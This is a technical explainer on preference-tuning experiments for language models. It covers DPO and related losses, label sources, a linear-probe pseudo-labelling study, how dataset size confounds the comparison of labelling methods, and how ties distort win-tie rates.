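# Separating a labelling method's contribution from dataset size in preference-tuning experiments

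## Background: preference tuning, label sources and pairwise evaluation

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a model that can already follow instructions and give it pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better response in each pair. They then adjust the model to favour the better responses. They use this stage to make answers more helpful, more factual and less harmful. The labels are the main expense. People have traditionally supplied them one pair at a time, and many researchers now look for cheaper sources, such as another AI model or a small classifier trained on a few hundred human judgements.

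Researchers test a cheap source of labels by tuning several models and comparing their answers. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) ran such an experiment in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* and published detailed tables. They trained a very small classifier on 500 labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and tuned language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the resulting data.

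### From a prompt to a labelled pair

Suppose a language model answers the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" twice. The model picks its words partly by chance, so the two answers will usually differ. One recommends blotting with cold water and warns against rubbing, while the other recommends bleach. These two responses to one prompt form a response pair, the unit used for labelling and training. A person or an automated method then picks the better response, and that choice is the label, which holds one bit of information.

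The gold label is the label treated as correct in an experiment, usually the one that came with the dataset. A pseudo-label is one that a model produces in its place. Gold labels can still be noisy, and some come from an AI.

Most methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good the response is, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two rewards:

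$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the labeller picks each response half the time. If the better response's reward is higher by 1, the labeller picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Under this model, we should therefore expect some labels to favour the worse response, mostly on pairs whose responses are about equally good.

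### Supervised fine-tuning and the reference model

Pretraining first teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this next-token training on a smaller set of instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference tuning usually starts from the resulting SFT checkpoint. Developers also keep a frozen copy of this checkpoint, called the reference model, to measure how far the tuned model has moved from it.

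The data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can already depend on preference labels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had no SFT checkpoint for their dialogue experiment, so they made one by fine-tuning a model on the response labelled as preferred in each pair. Galatolo and Beloucif instead used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, because it teaches some instruction following without the focus on helpfulness and harmlessness that preference tuning is supposed to add.

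### The training update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to tune a model on preference labels. Developers fit a separate reward model to the labelled pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula, then train the language model to produce responses that get high rewards. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the language model close to its reference model.

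Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. They start from a known result: the model that best trades reward against the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

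where $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that depends on the prompt alone. It is very costly to compute, but Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the two language models. Its building block is the log-ratio $s(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response $y$. For one labelled pair the loss is

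$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response labelled the winner and $y_l$ is the loser. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same quantity for the frozen reference model. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference, and Galatolo and Beloucif set it to 0.1. Training minimises the average of this loss over all labelled pairs. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL constraint still enters the loss through the reference model.

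The two models are identical when training begins, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms are zero, and the loss on the carpet pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The update then raises the probability of the cold-water answer and lowers that of the bleach answer. It is weighted by how badly the model currently orders the pair. The weight starts at one half, falls towards zero as the model ranks the cold-water answer further above the bleach answer, and approaches one if the model ranks the bleach answer far above the cold-water answer.

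If the label wrongly marks bleach as the winner, the prompt and both texts stay the same, and this pair's contribution to the first update simply changes sign. A wrong label can do more harm later in training, when the model may have learned from other pairs to order this one correctly, because the pair's weight increases when the model's ordering contradicts the label.

Three variants of DPO recur in experiments on cheap labels.

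- Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed margin, $1/(2\tau)$ in the notation of *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), where $\tau$ sets the strength of the constraint.
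- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable, so that $n$ pairs become $2n$ training examples.
- Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed for machine translation, drops the reference model and adds a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response, much as SFT would.

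The fixed margin in IPO addresses a concern about DPO. If one response wins every recorded comparison, Bradley-Terry implies an infinite gap in reward, and the KL penalty no longer restrains the model, however large $\beta$ is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% when there are only a few labels. With a single label per pair, the preference always looks like 100%, even if the label is wrong.

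### Where labels come from

Crowd workers are the classic label source. For Anthropic's dialogue data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), workers saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, or the more harmful one when the task was to provoke bad behaviour. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of this dataset, treats the forced choice as a separate problem, because workers had to pick a winner even when both responses were equally poor. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds that labellers disagree with each other and with the researchers who instruct them, sometimes enough to degrade the data severely.

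An AI judge is a language model that receives the prompt, both responses and usually some written criteria, and picks the better response. According to Jiang and colleagues, Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first method to use an AI judge, for harmlessness; later projects used commercial models such as GPT-4. A different method, also called IPO, from *IPO* (2025), derives preferences from the likelihoods that smaller language models compute instead of asking a model for a verdict. Galatolo and Beloucif object that AI judges supply their own preferences, which may differ from those of the people the tuned model is meant to serve.

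A reward model scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score is labelled as preferred. Xu and colleagues built most of their training data this way. For each source sentence, they took a human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by their own earlier model, had two quality-scoring models rate all three, and kept the best and the worst as a pair. The human translation was treated like the other two and could well be the one rejected. Some researchers use simpler rules, such as preferring the forum answer with more upvotes.

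The cheapest human-guided option is to train a small model on a seed set, a few hundred gold-labelled pairs, and have it label an unlabelled pool, a much larger collection of pairs whose gold labels are missing or hidden. The small model can be a conventional classifier. Galatolo and Beloucif mainly use a linear probe, which is simpler still. It works on activations, the internal numbers a language model computes as it reads a text:

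1. The language model reads a prompt followed by one of its responses, and the researchers record the activations at the last token, from layers near the middle of the network. They call this list of numbers $h$.
2. The probe computes $\sigma(Wh + b)$, a weighted sum squeezed into a score between 0 and 1. Training on the seed set adjusts the weights $W$ and the offset $b$ so that preferred responses score high and rejected ones low.
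3. For each pair in the pool, the probe scores both responses, and the one with the higher score becomes the winner.

Fitting the probe takes less than a minute on a single GPU. The language model does not change until the researchers run DPO or one of its variants on the newly labelled pool.

### The datasets

HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless") is Anthropic's crowd-worker dataset of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each ending in two alternative responses. The dataset is noisy. Galatolo and Beloucif cite about 63% agreement between annotators, where chance would give 50%. Two papers that report results "on HH-RLHF" may have trained on very different numbers of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues count 170,000 dialogues, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports 70,781 training pairs after removing samples of more than 512 tokens,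 and Galatolo and Beloucif use up to 50,000.

GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback dataset. According to *UltraFeedback* (2023), it scored four completions side by side for the fine-grained ratings, so that it would apply the same standard to all of them, and rated each one separately for overall quality. An experiment that matches the "original labels" on UltraFeedback has therefore matched GPT-4 rather than human labellers. Nectar, released in November 2023, probably has AI labels too, since Galatolo and Beloucif attribute it to the paper on Starling-7B, a chat model trained with reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

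TL;DR consists of Reddit posts and summaries of them. Stiennon and colleagues collected its preference labels by asking people to judge between pairs of summaries, and Rafailov and colleagues reused those labels.

### Comparing two tuned models

An arm of an experiment is one tuned model or a group of models trained identically. To compare two arms, researchers collect one answer from each model to every prompt in a set that neither has trained on, then pass each pair of answers to a judge, who may be a person or another language model. The judge returns a win, a tie or a loss for the first model. Galatolo and Beloucif use 500 samples per comparison and Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, an openly available language model, as the judge. They first tried much smaller judges, whose verdicts varied widely and included many ties. As a check, four people also judged 250 response pairs, with ties allowed.

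A tuned model's outputs can also be compared with human-written text instead of a second tuned model's outputs. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with the human-written ones in the TL;DR dataset. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, won about 57%. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. For the DPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge on 67 to 70% of comparisons, depending on the wording of its prompt, and two human judges agreed with each other on 65%. GPT-4 was therefore a usable substitute for human judges on this task, although AI judges have biases of their own.

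The SFT checkpoint is also a natural opponent, because preference tuning does not always help. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it gave virtually no gain over SFT alone in models of up to 7 billion parameters, though they expected larger gains from stronger base models. Researchers usually summarize the pairwise verdicts as a single number, often the win-tie rate, which is the share of comparisons that a model wins or ties.

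Galatolo and Beloucif's equal-budget experiment shows why such a figure can be hard to interpret. Each arm started with 500 gold labels from HH-RLHF. One arm ran DPO directly on those 500 pairs. The other trained a probe on the 500 labels, used it to label the pool, and ran DPO on 50,000 pairs. With Qwen 3 14B as the model, the probe arm won 47.0% of comparisons, lost 28.6% and tied 24.4%. Yet on this dataset the probe agrees with the human labels on only 57 to 62% of pairs. The probe arm had worse labels but a hundred times as many pairs, so we can't tell from the win rate alone how much of its lead came from each.

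## What a labelling method contributes, and which comparison measures it

### Four quantities behind "dataset size"

In a preference-tuning experiment, "dataset size" can refer to any of four quantities:

- gold labels used
- response pairs that the model trains on, whoever or whatever labelled them
- distinct prompts among those pairs, which limit the range of requests the model sees
- optimiser updates, the number of times training changes the model's weights

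The numbers of pairs, prompts and updates can vary independently. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, which make six possible pairs, so 6,000 pairs might cover 6,000 prompts or only 1,000. The number of updates depends on the batch size (how many pairs go into each update) and the number of passes through the data. Galatolo and Beloucif use a batch size of 64 and a single pass, so 500 pairs give 8 updates and 50,000 pairs give 782. They also gradually raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, over the first 100 updates. Training on 500 pairs therefore ends long before the learning rate reaches its full value.

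| Training set | Gold labels | Response pairs | Updates | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed set with gold labels | 500 | 500 | 8 | 1 |
| Pool with probe labels | 500 | 50,000 | 782 | 1 |
| Pool with gold labels | 50,000 | 50,000 | 782 | 1 |
| Seed set with gold labels, repeated | 500 | 500 | 782 | about 100 |

Galatolo and Beloucif ran three of the four arms; the repeated seed set is hypothetical. Two arms with equal gold labels may differ a hundredfold in the number of pairs they train on, and equalising the pairs may create a hundredfold difference in gold labels. Repeating the seed set equalises both gold labels and updates, but the model then sees each pair about a hundred times and may memorise it.

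Some researchers fix the number of training updates. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave every text classifier trained on a small clean dataset 6,000 updates, however few labels the dataset had. In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tuned one of their image generators for 1,000 updates of 128 pairs each. With 1,250 training pairs, the generator would see each pair about 102 times, and with 5,000 pairs about 26 times. Fixing the number of updates is reasonable, but it means that a model trained on a smaller dataset sees each example more often.

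Gold labels are also easy to undercount, because researchers use them for more than training. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, point out that in many papers on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, researchers train on 1,000 labels but use a validation set of about 7,000 more to choose their settings. Zhu and colleagues found the same habit in weak supervision, where researchers train on cheap, noisy labels from rules or other models. Without clean validation labels, the trained models were no better than the noisy labels. Training directly on the validation labels beat the specialised methods in almost every case. Galatolo and Beloucif chose their learning rate on 500 held-out examples, so if they used gold labels for this, the experiment's real budget was 1,000 labels.

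### The probe and the experiments around it

Galatolo and Beloucif fit their linear probe to single responses. With $h^+$ and $h^-$ for the activations of the preferred and rejected responses in a seed pair, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = -\sum_i \Big[\log f(h_i^+) + \log\big(1 - f(h_i^-)\big)\Big], \qquad f(h) = \sigma(Wh + b)$$

The 500 seed pairs become 1,000 examples, half "preferred" and half "rejected". In a 16-layer model, the activations come from layers 7, 8 and 9.

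When the probe compares two responses with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, the offset $b$ is the same for both and $\sigma$ always increases, so

$$f(h_1) > f(h_2) \iff W(h_1 - h_2) > 0$$

Anything that the prompt adds equally to both activations cancels, just as $Z(x)$ cancels in DPO. This may be why the probe is 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate at choosing between two responses than at classifying one response alone. Galatolo and Beloucif also tried dropping the pairs on which the probe was least confident, but this barely improved the labels and shrank the dataset, so they label every pair.

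They then tune the model that supplied the probe's activations, using DPO, IPO, CPO or KTO with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the weights. They do this for five models (Qwen 3 at 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion, and Gemma 3 at 4 billion) on HH-RLHF, Nectar and UltraFeedback. Since each model supplies the activations for its own probe, the 0.6B and 14B models train on different labels for the same pool. If the 14B model gains more, its labels may have been better, or it may have learned more from labels of similar quality.

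### Six arms and their contrasts

A full design would have six arms. In the table, $n$ is the size of the seed set and $N$ is the number of pairs from the pool.

| Arm | Training pairs | Label source | Gold labels used | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $n$ seed pairs | gold labels | $n$ | DPO on HH-RLHF only |
| B | $N$ pool pairs | the method under test | $n$ | all three datasets |
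| C | the same $N$ pairs | gold labels | $N$ | all three datasets |
| D | the same $N$ pairs | coin flips | 0 | all three datasets |
| E | the same $N$ pairs | a rival labeller with the same seed set | $n$ | absent |
| F | none (SFT checkpoint) | none | 0 | HH-RLHF only |

Comparing B with D measures the information in the method's labels. Both models are trained on the same text for the same number of updates, so if the labels carried no information, the two should perform about equally well.

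Comparing C with B measures how much imperfect labels reduce performance. They can also improve it, because gold labels are noisy too. Tao and Li (2024) made a comparison of this kind in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. They trained a small language model on human-labelled pairs, had it label the rest of the dataset, and compared a model tuned on those labels with one tuned on human labels for the same pairs. The comparison should be read with their SFT checkpoint in mind. They made it by fine-tuning on the responses that the small model chose, so its labels influence the tuned model during both SFT and DPO.

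Comparing B with E shows whether this particular method matters or whether any labeller with access to the pool would work as well. If a different classifier with the same 500 labels produces an equally good model, the linear probe isn't the reason for the gain, though it may still be attractive because it takes little compute.

D against F measures the effect of training without label information, and the expected result depends on the tuning method. Let $\Delta = s(y_1) - s(y_2)$ be the difference between the two log-ratios for a pair. Averaged over the coin flip, the DPO loss is

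$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This is lowest at $\Delta = 0$, where the SFT checkpoint starts, so on average coin flips give DPO nothing to learn. The model still drifts somewhat because each pair gets only one flip. CPO also has a term that trains the model to imitate the winning response, so with random labels it imitates whichever response the coin flip selected. That amounts to extra SFT on the pool, which could make the model better or worse.

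Comparing C with A measures the effect of dataset size when all the labels are gold. That includes the effects of more prompts and, unless the researchers hold the number of updates constant, more updates.

### Why the usual headline mixes several effects

Papers on cheap labels often lead with B against A: with the same few gold labels, the new method beats direct training. Suppose we can give each arm a quality score $Q$ on a common scale. Then

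$$Q_B - Q_A = (Q_C - Q_A) - (Q_C - Q_B)$$

The headline result equals the benefit of a larger dataset minus the loss from imperfect labels. A poor labeller can therefore beat direct training if the larger dataset helps enough. This equation holds for scores that each arm receives separately, such as an average reward, but not for win rates, which depend on the opponent.

Pham and colleagues published scores for image generators that we can put into this equation. Their arm B trained on 1,250 human-labelled pairs plus 3,750 pairs labelled by a vision-language model. The numbers below are PickScores, which a reward model for images assigns, after ordinary DPO.

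| Dataset and generator | A: 1,250 gold | B: 1,250 gold + 3,750 machine | C: 5,000 gold | B − A | C − A | C − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA-5K, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.84 | +0.04 | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| FiFA-5K, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.88 | −0.05 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.53 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.61 | +0.08 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

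For the SDXL generator, the headline gain is 0.04 on both datasets, but for different reasons. On FiFA-5K, the extra pairs added 0.27 with human labels, and most of that gain disappeared with machine labels. On HPDv2, the extra pairs added only 0.05 with human labels, and nearly all of it remained with machine labels. The differences are small and some are probably noise. Still, someone who saw only the comparison of B against A would conclude that the labeller did equally well on both datasets.

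With SD1.5 on HPDv2, training directly on a quarter of the labels matched full supervision. This also weakens the common claim that a labelling method "matches full supervision" with a quarter of the labels. Before we credit the labeller for that match, we need to see that full supervision is clearly better than training directly on the same quarter.

Galatolo and Beloucif present their B against A comparison as a way "to isolate the value of label propagation from any advantage due to dataset size". The comparison usefully removes the baseline's advantage in gold labels, but it introduces a difference in dataset size that favours the probe, because the probe arm trains on a hundred times as many pairs. To remove the size difference, they would have to compare probe labels with other labels on the same 50,000 pairs.

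The extra text can also help in ways that have little to do with preferences. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) combined 611 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback with 20,786 single responses from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations. Their method scores each UltraChat response with the reward implied by the model in training, then treats responses above a threshold as winners and the rest as losers. With Mistral 7B, it achieved a length-corrected win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. The best rival method achieved 18.2% with the same labels and 19.1% with ten times as many.

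Lee and colleagues then looked for benchmark questions that resembled something in UltraChat but nothing in the labelled pairs. One was how to sew a button on a shirt. UltraChat contained a detailed guide to this, and their model produced a similar one, while a KTO baseline answered in two short sentences. They describe this as a latent preference in the unlabelled data. A simpler explanation is that the model had trained on a good answer to almost the same question. The starting models had already trained on UltraChat during SFT, so the text may not have been entirely new, but the baselines did not train on it a second time. An arm with the same 20,786 responses but randomly assigned winners and losers would help separate the two explanations.

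### Label accuracy in place of a rival labeller

Galatolo and Beloucif compared their probe with other labelling methods, but only on how often each method's labels agreed with the gold labels. One of these methods was a LoRA classifier, a version of the language model that they fine-tuned on the same 500 labels to recognise preferred responses. Another was the instruction-tuned model itself, which judged the pairs using a written rubric.

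| Model and labeller | Gold labels | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B, linear probe | 500 | 57.7 ± 1.6% | 75.3 ± 4.0% | 62.1 ± 3.1% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, LoRA classifier | 500 | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, own judge | 0 | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, linear probe | 500 | 61.5 ± 1.9% | 79.0 ± 3.7% | 60.2 ± 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, own judge | 0 | 48.7% | 66.7% | 54.4% |
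| Gemma 3 4B, linear probe | 500 | 58.2 ± 1.8% | 77.7 ± 2.3% | 62.6 ± 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B, own judge | 0 | 51.2% | 85.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B, own judge | 0 | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

The probe figures are averages over three random seeds. Galatolo and Beloucif call the ± values 95% confidence intervals in one place and standard deviations in another. Either way, the probe's 1.2-point lead over the LoRA classifier on HH-RLHF is within the spread. That leaves the probe about 5 points ahead on UltraFeedback and about 10 behind on Nectar.

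The self-judging results are also mixed. On HH-RLHF, no model does better than about chance as its own judge, which supports the case for a probe. On Nectar, Gemma 3 4B labels pairs more accurately by judging them directly than its probe does, and it needs no gold labels. This is less surprising given that Nectar's labels probably came from an AI, but it still means that a full set of comparisons for arm E should include an AI judge as well as a second classifier.

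We cannot assume that the more accurate labeller produces the better model. Tao and Li compared four labellers by tuning OPT-1.3B on each one's labels. They trained three of the labellers, OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, on human-labelled pairs and prompted GPT-4 to act as the fourth. The three trained labellers gave nearly equal results, although the largest was more than sixty times the size of the smallest, and labels from OPT-125M sometimes worked better than GPT-4's.

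Pham and colleagues compared labellers that differed much more in accuracy. Their vision-language model agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, while CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions, agreed on about 50%, no better than chance. With the SDXL generator, ordinary DPO on FiFA-5K gave a PickScore of 22.61 using the vision-language model's labels and 22.50 using CLIP's. With SD1.5, the scores were 21.71 and 21.46. The more accurate labels gave higher scores with both generators, but with SDXL the 30-point difference in accuracy raised the score less than half as much as 3,750 extra human labels did.

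In reinforcement learning, too, more accurate reward models do not necessarily produce stronger language models, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies that found this. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark scores roughly indicated which weak reward models would train worse language models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model it was guiding, or had trained on different prompts. These reward models score new responses during training instead of labelling a fixed pool, so the evidence is indirect.

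Accuracy is a poor guide partly because it ignores which pairs a labeller gets wrong. Two labellers can both be right on 75% of pairs but affect training differently. If one makes its mistakes at random, they partly cancel over thousands of pairs. If the other makes all its mistakes by choosing the longer response, a model trained on its labels will learn to write longer answers. Galatolo and Beloucif found that their probe's errors on Nectar did tend to involve pairs with responses of different lengths.

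Without arm E, neither the 10-point deficit on Nectar nor the 5-point lead on UltraFeedback proves whether the probe or the LoRA classifier would have produced the better model. The classifier already existed, so adding that arm would have required only one more tuning run per setting.

### What pseudo-labels can add

The probe turns 500 labels into 50,000, but it doesn't ask anyone for a new opinion. Let $T$ stand for the preferences of the target population, $S$ for the $n$ seed labels, $X$ for all the text, $M$ for the pretrained model and $\hat{Y}$ for the pseudo-labels. The probe computes $\hat{Y}$ from $S$, $X$ and $M$ alone, so

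$$I(T; \hat{Y} \mid X, M) \le I(T; S \mid X, M) \le n \text{ bits}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the condition means "given the text and the pretrained model". The first inequality holds by the data-processing inequality, since no computation on the seed labels can add to the information they contain about the population. The second holds because each label is a single bit.

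The true figure for HH-RLHF is probably far below 500 bits. If two annotators agree 63% of the time, and depart from the prevailing view independently and at the same rate, each label matches that view about 75% of the time. Such a label carries about 0.2 bits, so the whole seed set carries roughly 100 bits.

The pseudo-labels can still help, because direct training may make poor use of the information in the seed labels. A pretrained model already represents much about response quality. Galatolo and Beloucif found that the activations for preferred and rejected responses have different averages before preference tuning. The seed labels therefore only have to help the probe find a direction that already exists, and a few hundred noisy labels may be enough for that.

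The model must still be trained to write the good answers that a probe can recognise. DPO on the pool trains it on 50,000 pairs labelled by the probe, which cover far more topics than the seed set. Only 8 small updates on 500 pairs may barely change the model, even if the labels are perfect. The probe arm can therefore do better without having any more information about the population.

In some methods, unlabelled data can also improve the labeller. Oliver and colleagues illustrate this with points that form two interlocking crescents, only a few of them labelled. The boundary between the crescents is unclear from the labelled points alone but becomes obvious when the unlabelled points are added. Galatolo and Beloucif fit the linear probe to the seed set alone, so the unlabelled pool doesn't improve it. The pool affects the result only afterwards, when the language model trains on it.

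Pseudo-labels can't supply a preference that neither the seed labels nor the pretrained model contains. Suppose the target population wants medical answers to mention traditional remedies, and none of the 500 seed pairs is about medicine. The probe will still label every medical pair in the pool, using whatever it learned from other topics. Training on fifty thousand pairs labelled this way would make the tuned model more consistent, but its medical answers would be no closer to what the population wants.

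Galatolo and Beloucif have some evidence that the choice of pretrained model matters here. They studied PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, grouped by location and age. In a pretrained model, preferred and rejected responses had clearly different average activations. In the standard fine-tuned version, the difference was much smaller or absent. They take this as a reason not to use aligned models as judges for such groups. It seems to me an equally good reason to check what a probe can detect in a model before relying on the probe's labels.

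### When only the whole pipeline matters

Comparing B against A is right for a practitioner who has 500 labels and a large pool and simply wants the best model she can get. She doesn't care whether the improvement comes from the labels, the text or the number of updates.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, evaluated weak supervision this way, partly in reply to Zhu and colleagues. They measured how many clean labels direct training needs before it outperforms a pipeline that also uses noisy labels. On four of six older benchmarks, fewer than 200 were enough. On two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories and product reviews into 31, direct training needed more than 1,000. The number therefore depends on the task, and a practitioner can measure it without knowing which part of the pipeline is responsible for its performance.

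Even so, her comparison is reliable only if its baseline is well tuned. Oliver and colleagues gave direct training and several semi-supervised methods 1,000 trials each to find good settings. An earlier paper had reported that one of these methods cut the error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the new experiments, the same method cut it from 20.26% to 16.37%. The gain shrank from about 22 points to about 4, largely because the baseline had improved. A practitioner with 500 preference labels would probably also try more than 8 updates before giving up on direct training.

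The other contrasts help her decide what to do next. If random labels work as well as the probe's, she can skip the labelling. If gold labels on the pool would do much better than the probe's, it may be worth paying for more annotation. If they would do no better than the seed set alone, a larger pool is unlikely to help. The source of the gain also matters if she wants to adapt a model to a particular community, as Galatolo and Beloucif do, because extra text and updates can raise the model's win rate with a general-purpose judge without bringing it closer to what that community prefers.

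## Ties, win-tie rates and sampling error

Researchers usually compare arms by having a judge evaluate pairs of answers, and some of the verdicts are ties. How researchers count these ties can determine whether a model looks better or worse than its opponent.

### Four scores from the same verdicts

Let $W$, $T$ and $L$ be the shares of comparisons that a model wins, ties and loses, so that $W + T + L = 1$. Four summaries are in common use.

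| Measure | Formula | Value for two equal models |
|---|---|---|
| Win-tie rate | $W + T$ | $(1+T)/2$ |
| Decided win rate | $W/(W+L)$ | 50% |
| Ties-as-half score | $W + T/2$ | 50% |
| Net win rate | $W - L$ | 0 |

The last two contain the same information, because $W + T/2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + (W - L)\big)$. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, appear to have used the ties-as-half score. They asked people to compare tuned models with the SFT checkpoint on 240 prompts, set the checkpoint's own score at 50%, and reported 58.13% for one model. This equals 139.5 wins out of 240, so a tie must have counted as half a win.

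The win-tie rate is the only one of the four whose value for equal models depends on the number of ties. If two models are equally good, they win equally often, so $W = L = (1-T)/2$ and

$$W + T = \frac{1-T}{2} + T = \frac{1+T}{2}$$

This value, the parity line, is 50% when there are no ties and 70% when 40% of comparisons are ties. The two models' win-tie rates add up to $1+T$, so both can be well above 50% in the same experiment. Subtracting the parity line from a model's win-tie rate gives $(W-L)/2$, which is half its net win rate. A model has therefore won more comparisons than it lost only if its win-tie rate is above the parity line.

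Galatolo and Beloucif report win-tie rates with the tie rate in brackets, so readers can calculate the win, tie and loss shares. For Llama 3.2 3B tuned with IPO on UltraFeedback, they report 74.0 (73.0) for the probe-label arm against the gold-label arm. The probe model therefore won 1.0% of comparisons and lost 26.0%. On 500 prompts, that is 5 wins, 365 ties and 130 losses. The table shows this result and three others, all for IPO, in percent or percentage points.

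| Probe-label arm against | W | T | L | Win-tie | Parity line | Decided | Ties as half | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gold labels, Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 1.0 | 73.0 | 26.0 | 74.0 | 86.5 | 3.7 | 37.5 | −25.0 |
| gold labels, Qwen 3 14B, UltraFeedback | 36.6 | 15.8 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 57.9 | 43.5 | 44.5 | −11.0 |
| gold labels, Llama 3.2 3B, Nectar | 14.8 | 75.6 | 9.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 60.7 | 52.6 | +5.2 |
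| random labels, Qwen 3 14B, HH-RLHF | 88.4 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 90.6 | 51.1 | 90.4 | 89.5 | +79.0 |

The probe's win-tie rate on UltraFeedback was much higher with Llama than with Qwen, but the order is reversed on the other three measures. The bottom two rows have almost the same win-tie rate, although the lead is narrow in one and very large in the other.

On HH-RLHF, Galatolo and Beloucif compared probe labels with gold labels in 20 settings (five models with four tuning methods each). The probe arm had a win-tie rate above 50% in ten settings, but in seven of those it lost more comparisons than it won. They mark in bold the settings where wins outnumber losses, but a reader who looks only at the win-tie rate will pick the wrong winner in those seven.

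The net win rate has a limitation of its own. Writing $D$ for the decided win rate, we have

$$W - L = (1-T)(2D-1)$$

so ties pull the net win rate towards zero even if the winner of the decided comparisons stays the same. A net win rate of 5 points might mean a slight advantage on every prompt or a large advantage on the few prompts where the answers differed. For this reason it is best to publish all three shares.

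### Where ties come from

Two arms of a preference-tuning experiment usually start from the same SFT checkpoint, so they will give similar answers if training changes them only a little. Galatolo and Beloucif kept the probe arm fixed and compared it with DPO baselines trained on different numbers of gold labels. With 500 gold labels, between 24.4% and 42.0% of comparisons were ties, depending on the model. With 5,000, the range was 6.4% to 27.2%, and the tie rate was lower for every model. The most likely reason is that the baselines trained on more labels had moved further from the checkpoint.

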